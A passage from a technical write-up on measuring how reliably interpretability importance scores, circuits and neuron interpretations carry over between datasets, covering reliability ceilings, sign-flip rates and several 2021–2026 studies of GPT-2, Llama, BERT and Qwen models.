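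All this depends on the errors in the two sets of scores being unrelated. If the datasets share some texts, or if resample ablation uses the same few replacement inputs for both, the scores will have errors in common. The correlation can then exceed the ceiling even if the components' importance isn't fixed across datasets.

### How much text each item needs

A score is an average over $n$ observations, so its reliability depends on $n$. Let $\rho_1$ be the reliability of a single observation, that is, the share of the variance between individual observations that is due to which item they belong to. Averaging $n$ independent observations leaves the variance of the true scores alone and divides the error variance by $n$. Substituting this into the definition of reliability gives

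$$\rho_n = \frac{\rho_1}{\rho_1 + (1-\rho_1)/n} = \frac{n\rho_1}{1 + (n-1)\rho_1}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910.

Suppose that 1.3% of the variance between single observations is due to the item, so $\rho_1 = 0.013$. With equally many observations on both datasets, the ceiling $\sqrt{\rho_n\rho_n}$ is simply $\rho_n$, and the predictions are:

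| Observations per item on each dataset | Reliability | Expected correlation if true scores agree perfectly | Expected correlation if true scores correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.46 |

With 10 observations per item, a measured correlation of 0.12 is therefore what we should expect if the property is perfectly fixed, but with 1,000 it would be strong evidence that the property is not perfectly fixed. When the items are words, as in Balogh's study, $n$ is the number of times each word occurs, so scores are much less reliable for rare words than for common ones.

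A large held-out dataset cannot make up for a small discovery dataset. With 10 observations per item on discovery dataset A and 100 on held-out dataset B, the ceiling on the correlation is $\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.57} = 0.26$. Unlimited text on B would raise it only to $\sqrt{0.12}$, or about 0.34. It is often worth scoring the discovery dataset again with more text from the same source before moving to a new dataset.

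The observations also have to be independent, and observations from the same article usually aren't. Suppose we take ten observations from each of ten articles, and errors within an article correlate at 0.2. These 100 observations carry about as much information as $100/(1 + 9 \times 0.2) \approx 36$ independent ones, which lowers the reliability from 0.57 to 0.32.

### Estimating the ceiling by splitting a dataset

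In practice nobody knows $\rho_1$ in advance, but a researcher can estimate the reliability from the discovery dataset alone, before touching the held-out data:

1. Split the dataset into two random halves, keeping each document whole.
2. Score every item on each half and correlate the two sets of scores. Call the result $r_{\text{half}}$.
3. Each half has only half the observations, so use the Spearman–Brown formula with $n = 2$ to estimate the reliability of the full-sized scores: $\rho = 2r_{\text{half}}/(1 + r_{\text{half}})$.
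4. Repeat with other random splits and average, since any one split may be lucky or unlucky.

In the example above, a dataset with 100 observations per item gives halves with 50 each, which should correlate at about 0.40. The adjustment gives $0.80/1.40 = 0.57$, the correct reliability for the full dataset. The same calculation gives the reliability of the held-out dataset, and the ceiling is the square root of the product of the two. If the held-out data isn't available yet, one can reasonably assume the same $\rho_1$ and adjust for the planned number of observations, though a new domain may well be noisier.

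If sentences from one article appeared in both halves, the ceiling would be too high, and a fixed property would seem to fall short of it.

Comparing two halves of a dataset also won't reveal errors that recur across inputs. If attribution patching overestimates a neuron's importance on nearly every input, it will do so in both halves, and the neuron's score will look reliable. The only way to catch this is to check some scores against real ablations.

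### How precise the correlation is

The measured correlation has an error of its own, because it comes from a limited number of items. Correlations near 1 or −1 have lopsided errors, so the usual approach is a transformation due to the statistician Ronald Fisher:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N-3}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, not the number of inputs. A 95% confidence interval for $z$ runs from $z - 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$ to $z + 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$. The formula $r = (e^{2z}-1)/(e^{2z}+1)$ converts its endpoints back to correlations.

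GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so a measured correlation of 0.57 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67, which is narrow enough to be useful. A measured correlation of 0.12 has an interval of −0.04 to 0.28, and excluding zero would take about 270 heads. With 10 observations per head and the figures above, a correlation of 0.12 is consistent both with a perfectly fixed property and with no relation, so the experiment could not have distinguished these hypotheses whatever the result. Doing this calculation before running the experiment would reveal the problem.

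The ceiling is uncertain too. If the halves of a dataset correlate at 0.40 over 144 heads, the estimated ceiling is 0.57. But the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between halves is 0.25 to 0.53, so the ceiling could be anywhere from about 0.40 to 0.69. A cross-dataset correlation of 0.45 would therefore not be clearly below the ceiling.

Fisher's formula works best when the scores are roughly normal and the items are independent. Importance scores often violate both conditions, because a few components have huge effects and components in the same layer tend to share errors. Resampling whole layers with replacement and recomputing the correlation each time gives a cruder interval, but it probably reflects the uncertainty better.

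### What selecting the top scorers does

Findings are usually about the items with the highest scores, and selecting those changes what to expect in two ways.

Their scores will probably fall. An item with a high measured score is likely to have had some luck as well as a high true score, and the luck won't repeat. If an item scores $x$ and the average across items is $\bar{x}$, its expected score on a fresh sample of the same kind of text is

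$$\bar{x} + \rho\,(x - \bar{x})$$

An item two standard deviations above the average should be only 1.14 above it on a fresh sample if the reliability is 0.57, and 0.24 above it if the reliability is 0.12, even though nothing about the item or the text has changed. This effect is called regression to the mean. Revelle recounts that Francis Galton called it "regression towards mediocrity" in the 1880s. Revelle and Condon warn in *Reliability* that it can produce apparent effects when tests are unreliable.

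A drop from the discovery scores to the scores on a new domain is weak evidence that the domain matters. A better comparison uses three sets of scores. The researcher selects components on one half of the discovery dataset, measures them on the other half to remove the effect of luck in the selection, and then measures them on the new domain. Only the drop from the second half to the new domain can reflect the change in the kind of text.

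Selection also lowers the correlation, because the selected items resemble one another more than the full set does. Suppose the relation between $x$ and $y$ is a straight line with the same amount of scatter everywhere. Keeping only some values of $x$ leaves the slope and the scatter as they were, but there is less variation in $x$ for the line to work on. If selection multiplies the standard deviation of $x$ by $u$, a correlation of $r$ becomes

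$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

Halving the spread turns a correlation of 0.5 into $0.25/\sqrt{0.8125}$, or about 0.28. Taking the top tenth of normally distributed scores reduces the spread to 41% of the original. A perfectly fixed property with a reliability of 0.57 would then show a correlation of only 0.27 among the selected items, and one with a reliability of 0.12 would show 0.05. When the most important heads are selected on one dataset and their scores barely correlate with those on another, the reduced spread alone may explain the low correlation.

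Choosing items only from the two extremes raises the correlation. If a researcher includes only the most helpful and most harmful heads, and this doubles the spread of importance scores, a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.76.

Reliability depends on the set of items in the same way. *Procedures in employment psychology* gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.50 in one group and 0.87 in a group whose scores are twice as spread out. The errors are the same size in both groups, but in the second they are smaller relative to the real differences. So a reliability computed on heads and MLP layers together can't be used as the ceiling for heads alone, nor can one computed on all heads be used for the top 20. Since selection lowers both the correlation and the ceiling, it is safest to correlate all the scored items and look at the selected ones separately.

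### How much scores vary in practice

Méloux and colleagues measured this variation for edges, the connections in language models. In GPT-2 Small, they patched every edge separately on each input for two tasks: picking the right name to complete a sentence, and completing a range of years with a later year than the one in the prompt. The standard deviation of the exact scores across inputs was often about half the mean. For edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the same scores, it was often larger than the mean.

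They conclude that the scores have a low signal-to-noise ratio and that finding a stable circuit from a limited sample is precarious. This is right about circuits, but the scores may still be reliable as a set. Their ratio compares an edge's variation across inputs with its own mean, whereas reliability compares that variation with the differences between edges. If the standard deviation of true scores across edges equals the typical standard deviation of an edge's score across inputs, scores from a single input have a reliability of 0.5, and scores averaged over 100 inputs have a reliability of 0.99.

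Even so, the membership of a circuit could be unstable. Suppose, for example, that two edges on either side of the cutoff have true scores of 1.00 and 0.95. If each score's standard deviation across inputs equals its mean, a sample of 100 inputs will rank the two edges in the wrong order about 36% of the time, assuming independent errors. If the standard deviation is half the mean, as it is for the exact scores, the figure is 23%. A circuit with many edges near the cutoff can therefore lose and gain several of them from one sample to the next while the correlation over all edges stays close to 1.

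For the circuits themselves, Méloux and colleagues used a more accurate gradient method based on integrated gradients. They added subject–verb agreement as a third task and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. They then varied the data in three ways. They resampled a dataset with replacement 100 times, a procedure known as bootstrapping. They drew new datasets from the same broader family, and they paraphrased the prompts. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561 for resampling, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases:

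| Model and task | Resampled | New datasets | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, names | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 Small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
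| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The 1.00 for GPT-2 Small is less impressive than it looks, because the standard method found a circuit with only one edge for that task.

### Why resampling looked less stable than new data

These results are odd because a new dataset changes everything that a resample changes, and perhaps the kind of text as well, so circuits should agree less across datasets than across resamples. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But new datasets also have sampling noise, so this can't explain why circuits look more stable across datasets.

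The mix of tasks can't explain the gap either. The average for paraphrases leaves out subject–verb agreement, because its prompts were too simple to reword. But the gap is wider when we compare only the five combinations of model and task that all three conditions share, where the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Bootstrap resamples should make scores look more stable than fresh samples of the same size would. The resamples all come from one dataset, so they share its sampling error, and each adds some of its own. Suppose true differences and sampling error each have a variance of 1, and resampling adds error with a variance of 1. Scores from two fresh samples then correlate at $1/(1+1) = 0.50$, while scores from two resamples correlate at $(1+1)/(1+1+1) = 0.67$.

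The most likely explanation is that the three conditions differed in something besides the type of change. The circuits for names in Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs under resampling, but on only 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone is very unlikely to have made them four times as inaccurate. On the year task, though, the error rates were similar (21% and 24%) and the overlaps still differed (0.42 and 0.74), so whatever lowered the accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference in overlap.

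Larger datasets in the other two conditions would explain the gap, but the paper doesn't give their sizes. The paraphrased versions may also have kept the same names and years, and would then share much of their sampling error. Either way, the numbers are not evidence that circuits are more robust to a change of text than to a change of sample. Testing that would require fresh samples and samples with changed text, all of equal size and analysed with the same method.

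### Sensitivity to the method, and a proposed threshold

Méloux and colleagues also held the data fixed and changed the method. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they produced circuits using seven ways of estimating and averaging the scores, and compared them with the most typical circuit of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.086 on the year task and 0.071 on the name task. These circuits are tiny, and their sizes imply that 0.086 means three edges in common out of 35, and 0.071 means one out of 14. On the name task, all seven circuits also disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, so none was a good account of the model.

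The Jaccard index also penalises differences in size. In Llama-3.2-1B, one method found a circuit of 448 edges for the name task, while the most typical circuit had seven. Their Jaccard index was only 0.016 (7/448). All seven edges were in the larger circuit, so the low score came entirely from the difference in size.

Varying many settings at once on the year task in GPT-2 Small produced hundreds of different circuits, but only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and 94 appeared in at least 30%. The vast majority of edges were unimportant under every combination tested, and the circuits differed only in which of the remaining few hundred they included.

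The choice of replacement activation also matters. When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the input embeddings, the circuit changed with the amount of noise, and overlaps between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. They recommend trying several intervention strengths, reporting how sensitive the results are to each setting, and bootstrapping every circuit. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

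Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.8 share 89% of their edges. Among the eight combinations in the table, only the circuit with a single edge meets this demanding standard. The threshold may be a useful warning sign, but because it is fixed, it doesn't adjust for circuit size or the number of edges near the cutoff. It also can't replace a held-out dataset. A circuit could easily pass because its dataset is large and uniform, and then fail on any other kind of text.

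### Reducing the noise

Some of the variation comes from the gradient estimate and not from the model, and better estimates can remove it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a change to the method that Méloux and colleagues used. Both versions move the input from a corrupted prompt to a clean one in $K$ steps. Write $a^k$ for an activation at step $k$ and $M'_k$ for the gradient of the output measure with respect to it. The existing score (IG, for integrated gradients) and the new one, called conductance, are

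$$I_{\text{IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} M'_k, \qquad I_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} M'_k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

The older score gives every step's gradient equal weight, while conductance weights it by how far the activation moved in that step. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.2 in one step and from 0.2 to 1 in the next, and the output's gradient with respect to it is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. Conductance gives 0.2, which equals the total change in the output, while the older score gives 0.5.

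Wu and colleagues took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and compared the circuits across samples, in four models and three tasks. Circuits from conductance overlapped at least as much as those from the older method. The two sets of circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well, so any extra overlap didn't come from choosing the same irrelevant edges every time. Conductance can increase the overlap only up to a point, because the exact scores also vary between inputs.

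More data reduces that part of the noise. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, looked for the circuits that vision transformers use to recognise particular kinds of object. They found 20 circuits per class, each from a different sample of 128 images. Circuits for the same class had Jaccard indices of about 0.6 to 0.8, and 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs. The overlap rose steadily as they repeatedly doubled the sample size from 8 to 128 images.

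Żukowska and colleagues take the remaining disagreement as a sign of real redundancy, with several overlapping circuits able to do the same job. Redundancy may explain part of it, but the Spearman–Brown formula would also predict a steady rise from sampling noise alone, and the rise shows no sign of having levelled off at 128 images. Their method may add variation because it removes edges one at a time, so an early difference can affect every later choice. Running it repeatedly on the same images would show how much of the disagreement arises this way.

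More data helps less when a dataset mixes several kinds of prompt. Wu and colleagues computed a circuit in GPT-2 Small separately for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts covering many sentence templates. The circuits fell into two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Because circuits within a group overlap, noise in single-prompt circuits can't explain why the two groups differ.

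They conclude that researchers should analyse templates separately, and the arithmetic supports this. In a pooled dataset, real differences between templates count as variation between inputs, so scores look noisier than they are. An edge's pooled average also depends on the mix of templates, like the score of the head that helped on questions and hurt on statements. That average could be very reliable without describing what the edge does on any one template.

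Separate analysis also gives each template its own ceiling. Wu and colleagues give an example where the difference between templates affected the output. They applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to a prompt that began "The teachers the parent". The circuits found for the two prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.13. In the full model, the probability of the right verb form was 0.12 higher than that of the wrong one. With the first prompt's circuit, it was 0.22 lower.

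## Counting sign flips and lost status

A correlation does not depend on where zero lies, but many uses of an importance score depend mostly on its sign. An engineer who wants a smaller model might delete the heads with negative scores, since the loss falls without them. If those heads have positive scores on the text that users send, deleting them makes the model worse. The same problem arises when a system skips a component on inputs where it seems to do harm, or when a researcher amplifies one because it seems to help.

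The sign-flip rate is the share of all scored items whose score is positive on one dataset and negative on the other. The retention rate covers only the items that passed a threshold $t$ on the discovery dataset, and is the share of them that pass it again on the held-out one. With $x_c$ and $y_c$ for an item's two scores and $N$ for the number of items,

$$F = \frac{\#\{c : x_c\,y_c < 0\}}{N}, \qquad R = \frac{\#\{c : x_c \ge t \text{ and } y_c \ge t\}}{\#\{c : x_c \ge t\}}$$

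Of the eight invented heads used earlier to compare correlations, heads 3 and 8 change sign, so the flip rate is 25%. With a threshold of 0.08, heads 1 to 4 pass on dataset A and only heads 1 and 2 pass on B, so the retention rate is 50%. Head 4 drops from 0.08 to 0.01, so it loses its status without changing sign. This weakens a claim that heads 1 to 4 do a job together, but it matters less when deciding whether head 4 is safe to keep.

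Components can also keep their status on new data. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.974 between the scores of 144 heads on a discovery set and a held-out set. The top five heads from the discovery set also had a larger average effect on the held-out set than random heads or heads from the same layers. The p-value was 0.001 for each comparison, about the lowest that 1,000 random draws can give. Even so, the evidence that these heads were specific to the task was not robust.

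The same paper describes a coding error whose results could be mistaken for a failed replication. Zeroing a head's channels after the layer has mixed the heads' outputs doesn't isolate that head. On a copying task, the scores from this faulty version correlated at 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

### What chance predicts

Suppose that the scores on each dataset follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and that the two sets correlate at $r$. We can picture each item as a random point in a plane, and its two scores as the point's positions along two axes that meet at an angle $\theta$, where $\cos\theta = r$. The scores have opposite signs when the point falls in either of two wedges, each with angle $\theta$. Since the point is equally likely to lie in any direction, the flip rate is $2\theta/2\pi$, or

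$$F = \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

This gives 50% when $r$ is 0, 33% when it is 0.5 and 14% when it is 0.9. Even a strong correlation leaves many flips, because many scores lie close to zero.

If the property is perfectly fixed, the $r$ to use is the correlation ceiling from the previous section. Here are the predictions for the same example, in which 1.3% of the variance between single observations is due to the item. The last column assumes that the researcher selects the top tenth of items on one dataset and applies the matching cutoff to the other:

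| Observations per item on each dataset | Expected correlation | Expected sign-flip rate | Expected retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 46% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.57 | 31% | 37% |
| 300 | 0.80 | 21% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 12% | 74% |
| Any number, if the scores are unrelated | 0 | 50% | 10% |

With 100 observations per item, a researcher could see nearly a third of all items flip sign and almost two thirds of the top items lose their status, even though the items do not differ between the datasets.

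Fewer sign flips are expected by chance when most scores have the same sign. If a share $p_A$ of items is positive on dataset A and a share $p_B$ on dataset B, unrelated scores flip at a rate of $p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)$. With 90% positive on both, that is 18%. An observed flip rate of 18% would then mean that an item's sign on one dataset doesn't help predict its sign on the other, even though the rate is well below the 50% expected when signs are evenly split. A raw figure, such as the 26.8% of words that changed sign in Balogh's study, therefore needs a baseline from the same data.

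The natural baseline for a selected group's flip rate is the flip rate of the unselected items. For a finding about 20 helpful heads, these should be the other heads that had positive scores on the discovery dataset. Those heads will usually have smaller scores, so noise alone should make them flip somewhat more often. If the selected heads flip just as often, the selection probably did not pick out anything that generalises across datasets.

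### Flips that come from noise

Take a head with a true score of 0.05 on both datasets, and suppose its effect varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.2. An average over 10 inputs has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{10} = 0.063$. The chance that the measured score has the wrong sign is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.05}{0.063}\right) \approx 0.21$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The head appears to flip when exactly one of its two scores has the wrong sign, which happens $2 \times 0.21 \times 0.79$, or about 34%, of the time. With 100 inputs per dataset, this falls to about 1%.

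The simplest remedy is to count flips only among items whose scores are clearly different from zero on both datasets, say by two standard errors. The researcher should also report how many items this leaves out, since a high flip rate among the few that remain may not hold for the rest. An item that fails the test could still have reversed its role, but there isn't enough data to tell.

Two standard errors is too lenient a threshold when thousands of components are tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard software found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem. A false sign flip is most likely when a component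 clearly helps on one dataset and has no effect on the other. Such a component has about a 2.5% chance of appearing clearly harmful on the second dataset. If all 4,096 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 Medium were like this, about 100 would show false flips.

Another remedy keeps every item but weights it by the smaller of its two absolute scores, so a flip between 0.10 and −0.02 counts for only 0.02. For the eight invented heads, this lowers the flip rate from 25% to 4%. Head 1 accounts for most of the drop, and without it the weighted rate is 17%. Both the weighted and unweighted rates are worth reporting when a few components are much more important than the others.

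### One BERT neuron on three corpora

The best-known warning about findings from a single dataset is older than most of this work and didn't involve ablation. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied whether individual neurons in BERT have meanings that people can recognise. They used "neuron" for one of the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces at a special opening token, not for the MLP neurons described earlier. Researchers often treat these 768 numbers together as a summary of the sentence. To interpret a neuron, they looked for a common theme in the sentences that gave it its highest values.

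The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 differed between datasets, although the model was the same. Among Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from online novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who looked only at the Quora questions might reasonably have called 221 a neuron for song titles. Bolukbasi and colleagues say that many other neurons behaved similarly.

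They then checked this more systematically with four corpora: the Quora questions, the novels, a random sample of Wikipedia, and the Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset called QNLI. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions (arbitrary weighted mixtures of the 768 numbers), and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences was therefore no evidence that neurons were special.

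Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. This average probably rests on few neurons, because the 25 sets in the neuron results seem to be spread over the corpora, each showing one neuron on one corpus. The study also didn't compare two samples of the same corpus, so some of the distinct patterns may reflect only which ten sentences happened to rank highest.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each corpus covers a narrow range of language. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from BERT's output with high accuracy. The top sentences for a neuron therefore come from a different region of BERT's output space in each corpus.

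The second is that BERT gives similar sentences similar outputs. The sentences at one extreme of any direction will often be close neighbours, and neighbours tend to share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. To test this, the researchers measured how closely a neuron's top sentences resembled a set of nearest neighbours. The score averaged 0.026 for directions where annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't. It was higher for directions with a pattern in all four corpora, but the difference was statistically clear in only two.

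The third cause is that people see patterns too readily. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6. The illusion persisted without unusual sentences, which were another possible cause because the most unusual 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of the top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons.

### Word counts along a neuron

Ten sentences are a small part of a corpus, so Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked at how word frequencies change over a neuron's whole range. They sorted each corpus by the neuron's value, cut it into five equal groups and counted how often a word appeared in each. They called a neuron–word pair monotonic if the count rose at every step or fell at every step. If the five counts were in random order, 1.7% of pairs would be monotonic. For the 915 words and other tokens common to all four corpora, 22.7%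 to 29.6% of pairs were monotonic, depending on the corpus.

Their results also give the share of pairs that were monotonic in two corpora at once, the share that rose in both and the share that fell in both. What remains must have risen in one and fallen in the other. For the novels and QNLI, that is $7.4 - 3.0 - 2.9 = 1.5$ percentage points, or 20% of the pairs that were monotonic in both:

| Corpora | Monotonic in both | Expected if independent | Share of the pairs monotonic in both that had opposite directions |
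|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI and Wikipedia | 10.9% | 6.7% | 2% |
| Novels and Wikipedia | 9.9% | 8.0% | 13% |
| Novels and Quora | 9.2% | 7.5% | 15% |
| QNLI and Quora | 7.7% | 6.3% | 17% |
| Wikipedia and Quora | 9.8% | 8.2% | 17% |
| Novels and QNLI | 7.4% | 6.1% | 20% |

The last two columns are calculated from rounded percentages. The 2% could be anything from about 0.5% to 3%, and the other shares could be off by about two percentage points.

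Persistence and sign agreement lead to different conclusions about whether these relations between neurons and words are specific to one corpus. Outside the two sets drawn from Wikipedia, the share of pairs that were monotonic in both corpora was only about 1.2 times what we would expect if the corpora were unrelated, which suggests that most of the relations are corpus-specific. But pairs that were monotonic in both had the same direction 80% to 87% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance, which suggests otherwise.

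The two results are compatible. If results on the novels and QNLI were independent, about 3.1% of pairs would be monotonic in the same direction and 3.1% in opposite directions. The actual figures were 5.9% and 1.5%. The excess and the shortfall partly cancel in the total, so persistence looks closer to chance than it should. The test for a monotonic pair is also strict, and a little noise in one of the five counts can make a pair fail. A weak but real trend may therefore often pass in one corpus and fail in another.

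Word frequency can also distort persistence, though not the signs. Common words have less noisy counts, so they can pass the test more often in every corpus, which would raise the joint share even if the directions were unrelated.

The 2% for QNLI and Wikipedia is roughly the reversal rate to expect when the kind of text stays the same. The other pairs have far higher rates, 13% to 20%, so most of their reversals probably reflect real differences between kinds of text. Many trends carry over to other corpora, but a substantial minority of those that look clear in both corpora reverse direction. A researcher who reported only the correlation or only the persistence would miss these reversals.

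### Whether neurons have one main job

The BERT results helped persuade researchers that individual neurons were a poor unit of study. Three publications from late 2026 argue that this view was too pessimistic, at least for the MLP neurons of current language models.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how far into a neuron's weak activations one looks and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

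Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more of the evidence in a companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They grouped the situations in which each neuron of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B matters by the circuits it takes part in. Most neurons had a single group, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, though some had several unrelated roles. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

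In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

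A neuron could therefore do the same thing on every corpus while its top sentences suggest different meanings on different corpora. This may explain some cases like neuron 221, though it can't be assumed for BERT, whose "neurons" were a different kind of object. The measure also concerns two concepts at once, so it doesn't rule out a neuron that adds one concept on news and another on code.

A neuron's importance score can also change sign between datasets when the neuron has only one function. An MLP neuron's direct contribution to the residual stream is its activation multiplied by a column of $W_{\text{proj}}$ that is the same for every input. If that contribution makes "John" more likely, it lowers the loss when the next word is "John" and may raise it when the next word is "Peter", so the sign of the neuron's average score can depend on the mix of texts.

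It is also uncertain how far the new findings extend. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the LessWrong forum, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This result is relevant to how many neurons a researcher has to read, but it doesn't test the 90% estimate.

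Another of their results is more relevant to datasets. In mixture-of-experts models, the neurons inside an expert respond strongly to only a few distinct tokens, but this holds only for the tokens that the model sends to that expert. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method, so much of the selectivity came from sorting the tokens. They haven't yet checked the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

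Also on LessWrong, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire findings rest on and suggests trying gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Using these texts would make a good version of the 2021 test. The researcher would write each neuron's description from one corpus, then measure how well it predicts the neuron's behaviour on the others.

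### Redundant parts can trade places

If two parts carry nearly the same information, which one ranks higher may be close to arbitrary, so their order can flip for reasons that have little to do with the kind of text. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a result of this kind for input features, the data columns a model uses to make predictions. They mostly use SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features, and compare models trained with different random seeds or on different samples of the data, so their results concern variants of a model rather than datasets.

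Suppose that two equally good models rank features $j$ and $k$ in opposite orders. A ranking that covers every pair has to put one of these features first, say $j$. If the ranking must also be the same for all models, it is wrong for the model that relies more on $k$. So no ranking can match every model, stay the same across models and order every pair.

In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour cell size correlate at 0.98, and their order of importance flipped 48% of the time across 50 models. Two other features correlate at 0.82 but differ clearly in importance, and their order flipped only 2% of the time. So frequent flips require similar importance as well as a high correlation.

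Caraker and colleagues also give a formula for how often a single model reverses the average order of a pair. If $\Delta$ is the average gap between the two features' scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap across models, the rate is approximately

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is the same calculation as for the head with a true score of 0.05, since two items swap ranks when the difference between their scores changes sign. In a test on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets, the formula predicted a swap rate of 22.7% for pairs where $\Delta/\sigma$ was between 0.5 and 1, and the actual rate was 22.9%. For pairs below 0.5, it predicted 40.1% and the actual rate was 18.0%, so it overstates the instability of the closest pairs.

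One comparison is closer to a change of dataset. In the breast cancer data, 162 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable when each model had its own training and test split, compared with 102 when all models shared one fixed split. Caraker and colleagues attribute the difference to the changing test data, but the training data changed too, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

The formula also applies to components in a fixed model if $\sigma$ is the standard error of the gap on one dataset. For the earlier example of two edges near a circuit's cutoff, it gives the same 36% chance that one sample of 100 inputs ranks them in the wrong order. Two such samples would give different orders 46% of the time. If the edges are redundant, one may therefore replace the other in the circuit even though the model does the same thing.

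For correlated features, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging scores over at least 25 models, accepting ties and reporting the group's total. The separate scores of two redundant heads understate their combined effect, so it is better to ablate both at once on each dataset and compare the joint scores. If the joint score stays about the same across datasets while the heads swap ranks, the retention rate includes a loss that makes no difference to what the model computes.

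## The test applied to words and the MLP's nonlinearity

In March 2026, Balogh studied when an MLP layer needs its nonlinear function $\sigma$. Early results suggested that function words such as "the" and "since" needed the nonlinearity and content words did not. Unusually, Balogh then checked this pattern on new text and withdrew it. The list of individual words that seemed to need the nonlinearity most did not generalise to other text.

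Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinearity depends on context and isn't a property of words. That may well be right, but the cross-corpus numbers are weaker evidence for it than they look, because noise alone could have produced most of them.

### A linear stand-in for the MLP

One way to find out how much $\sigma$ matters is to replace the whole layer with the best possible matrix and constant and see how much worse the model predicts. For each layer, Balogh ran the model on 10,000 tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded the layer's inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$. The linear surrogate is $Wx + b$, where $W$ and $b$ minimise

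$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - (W x_i + b)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2$$

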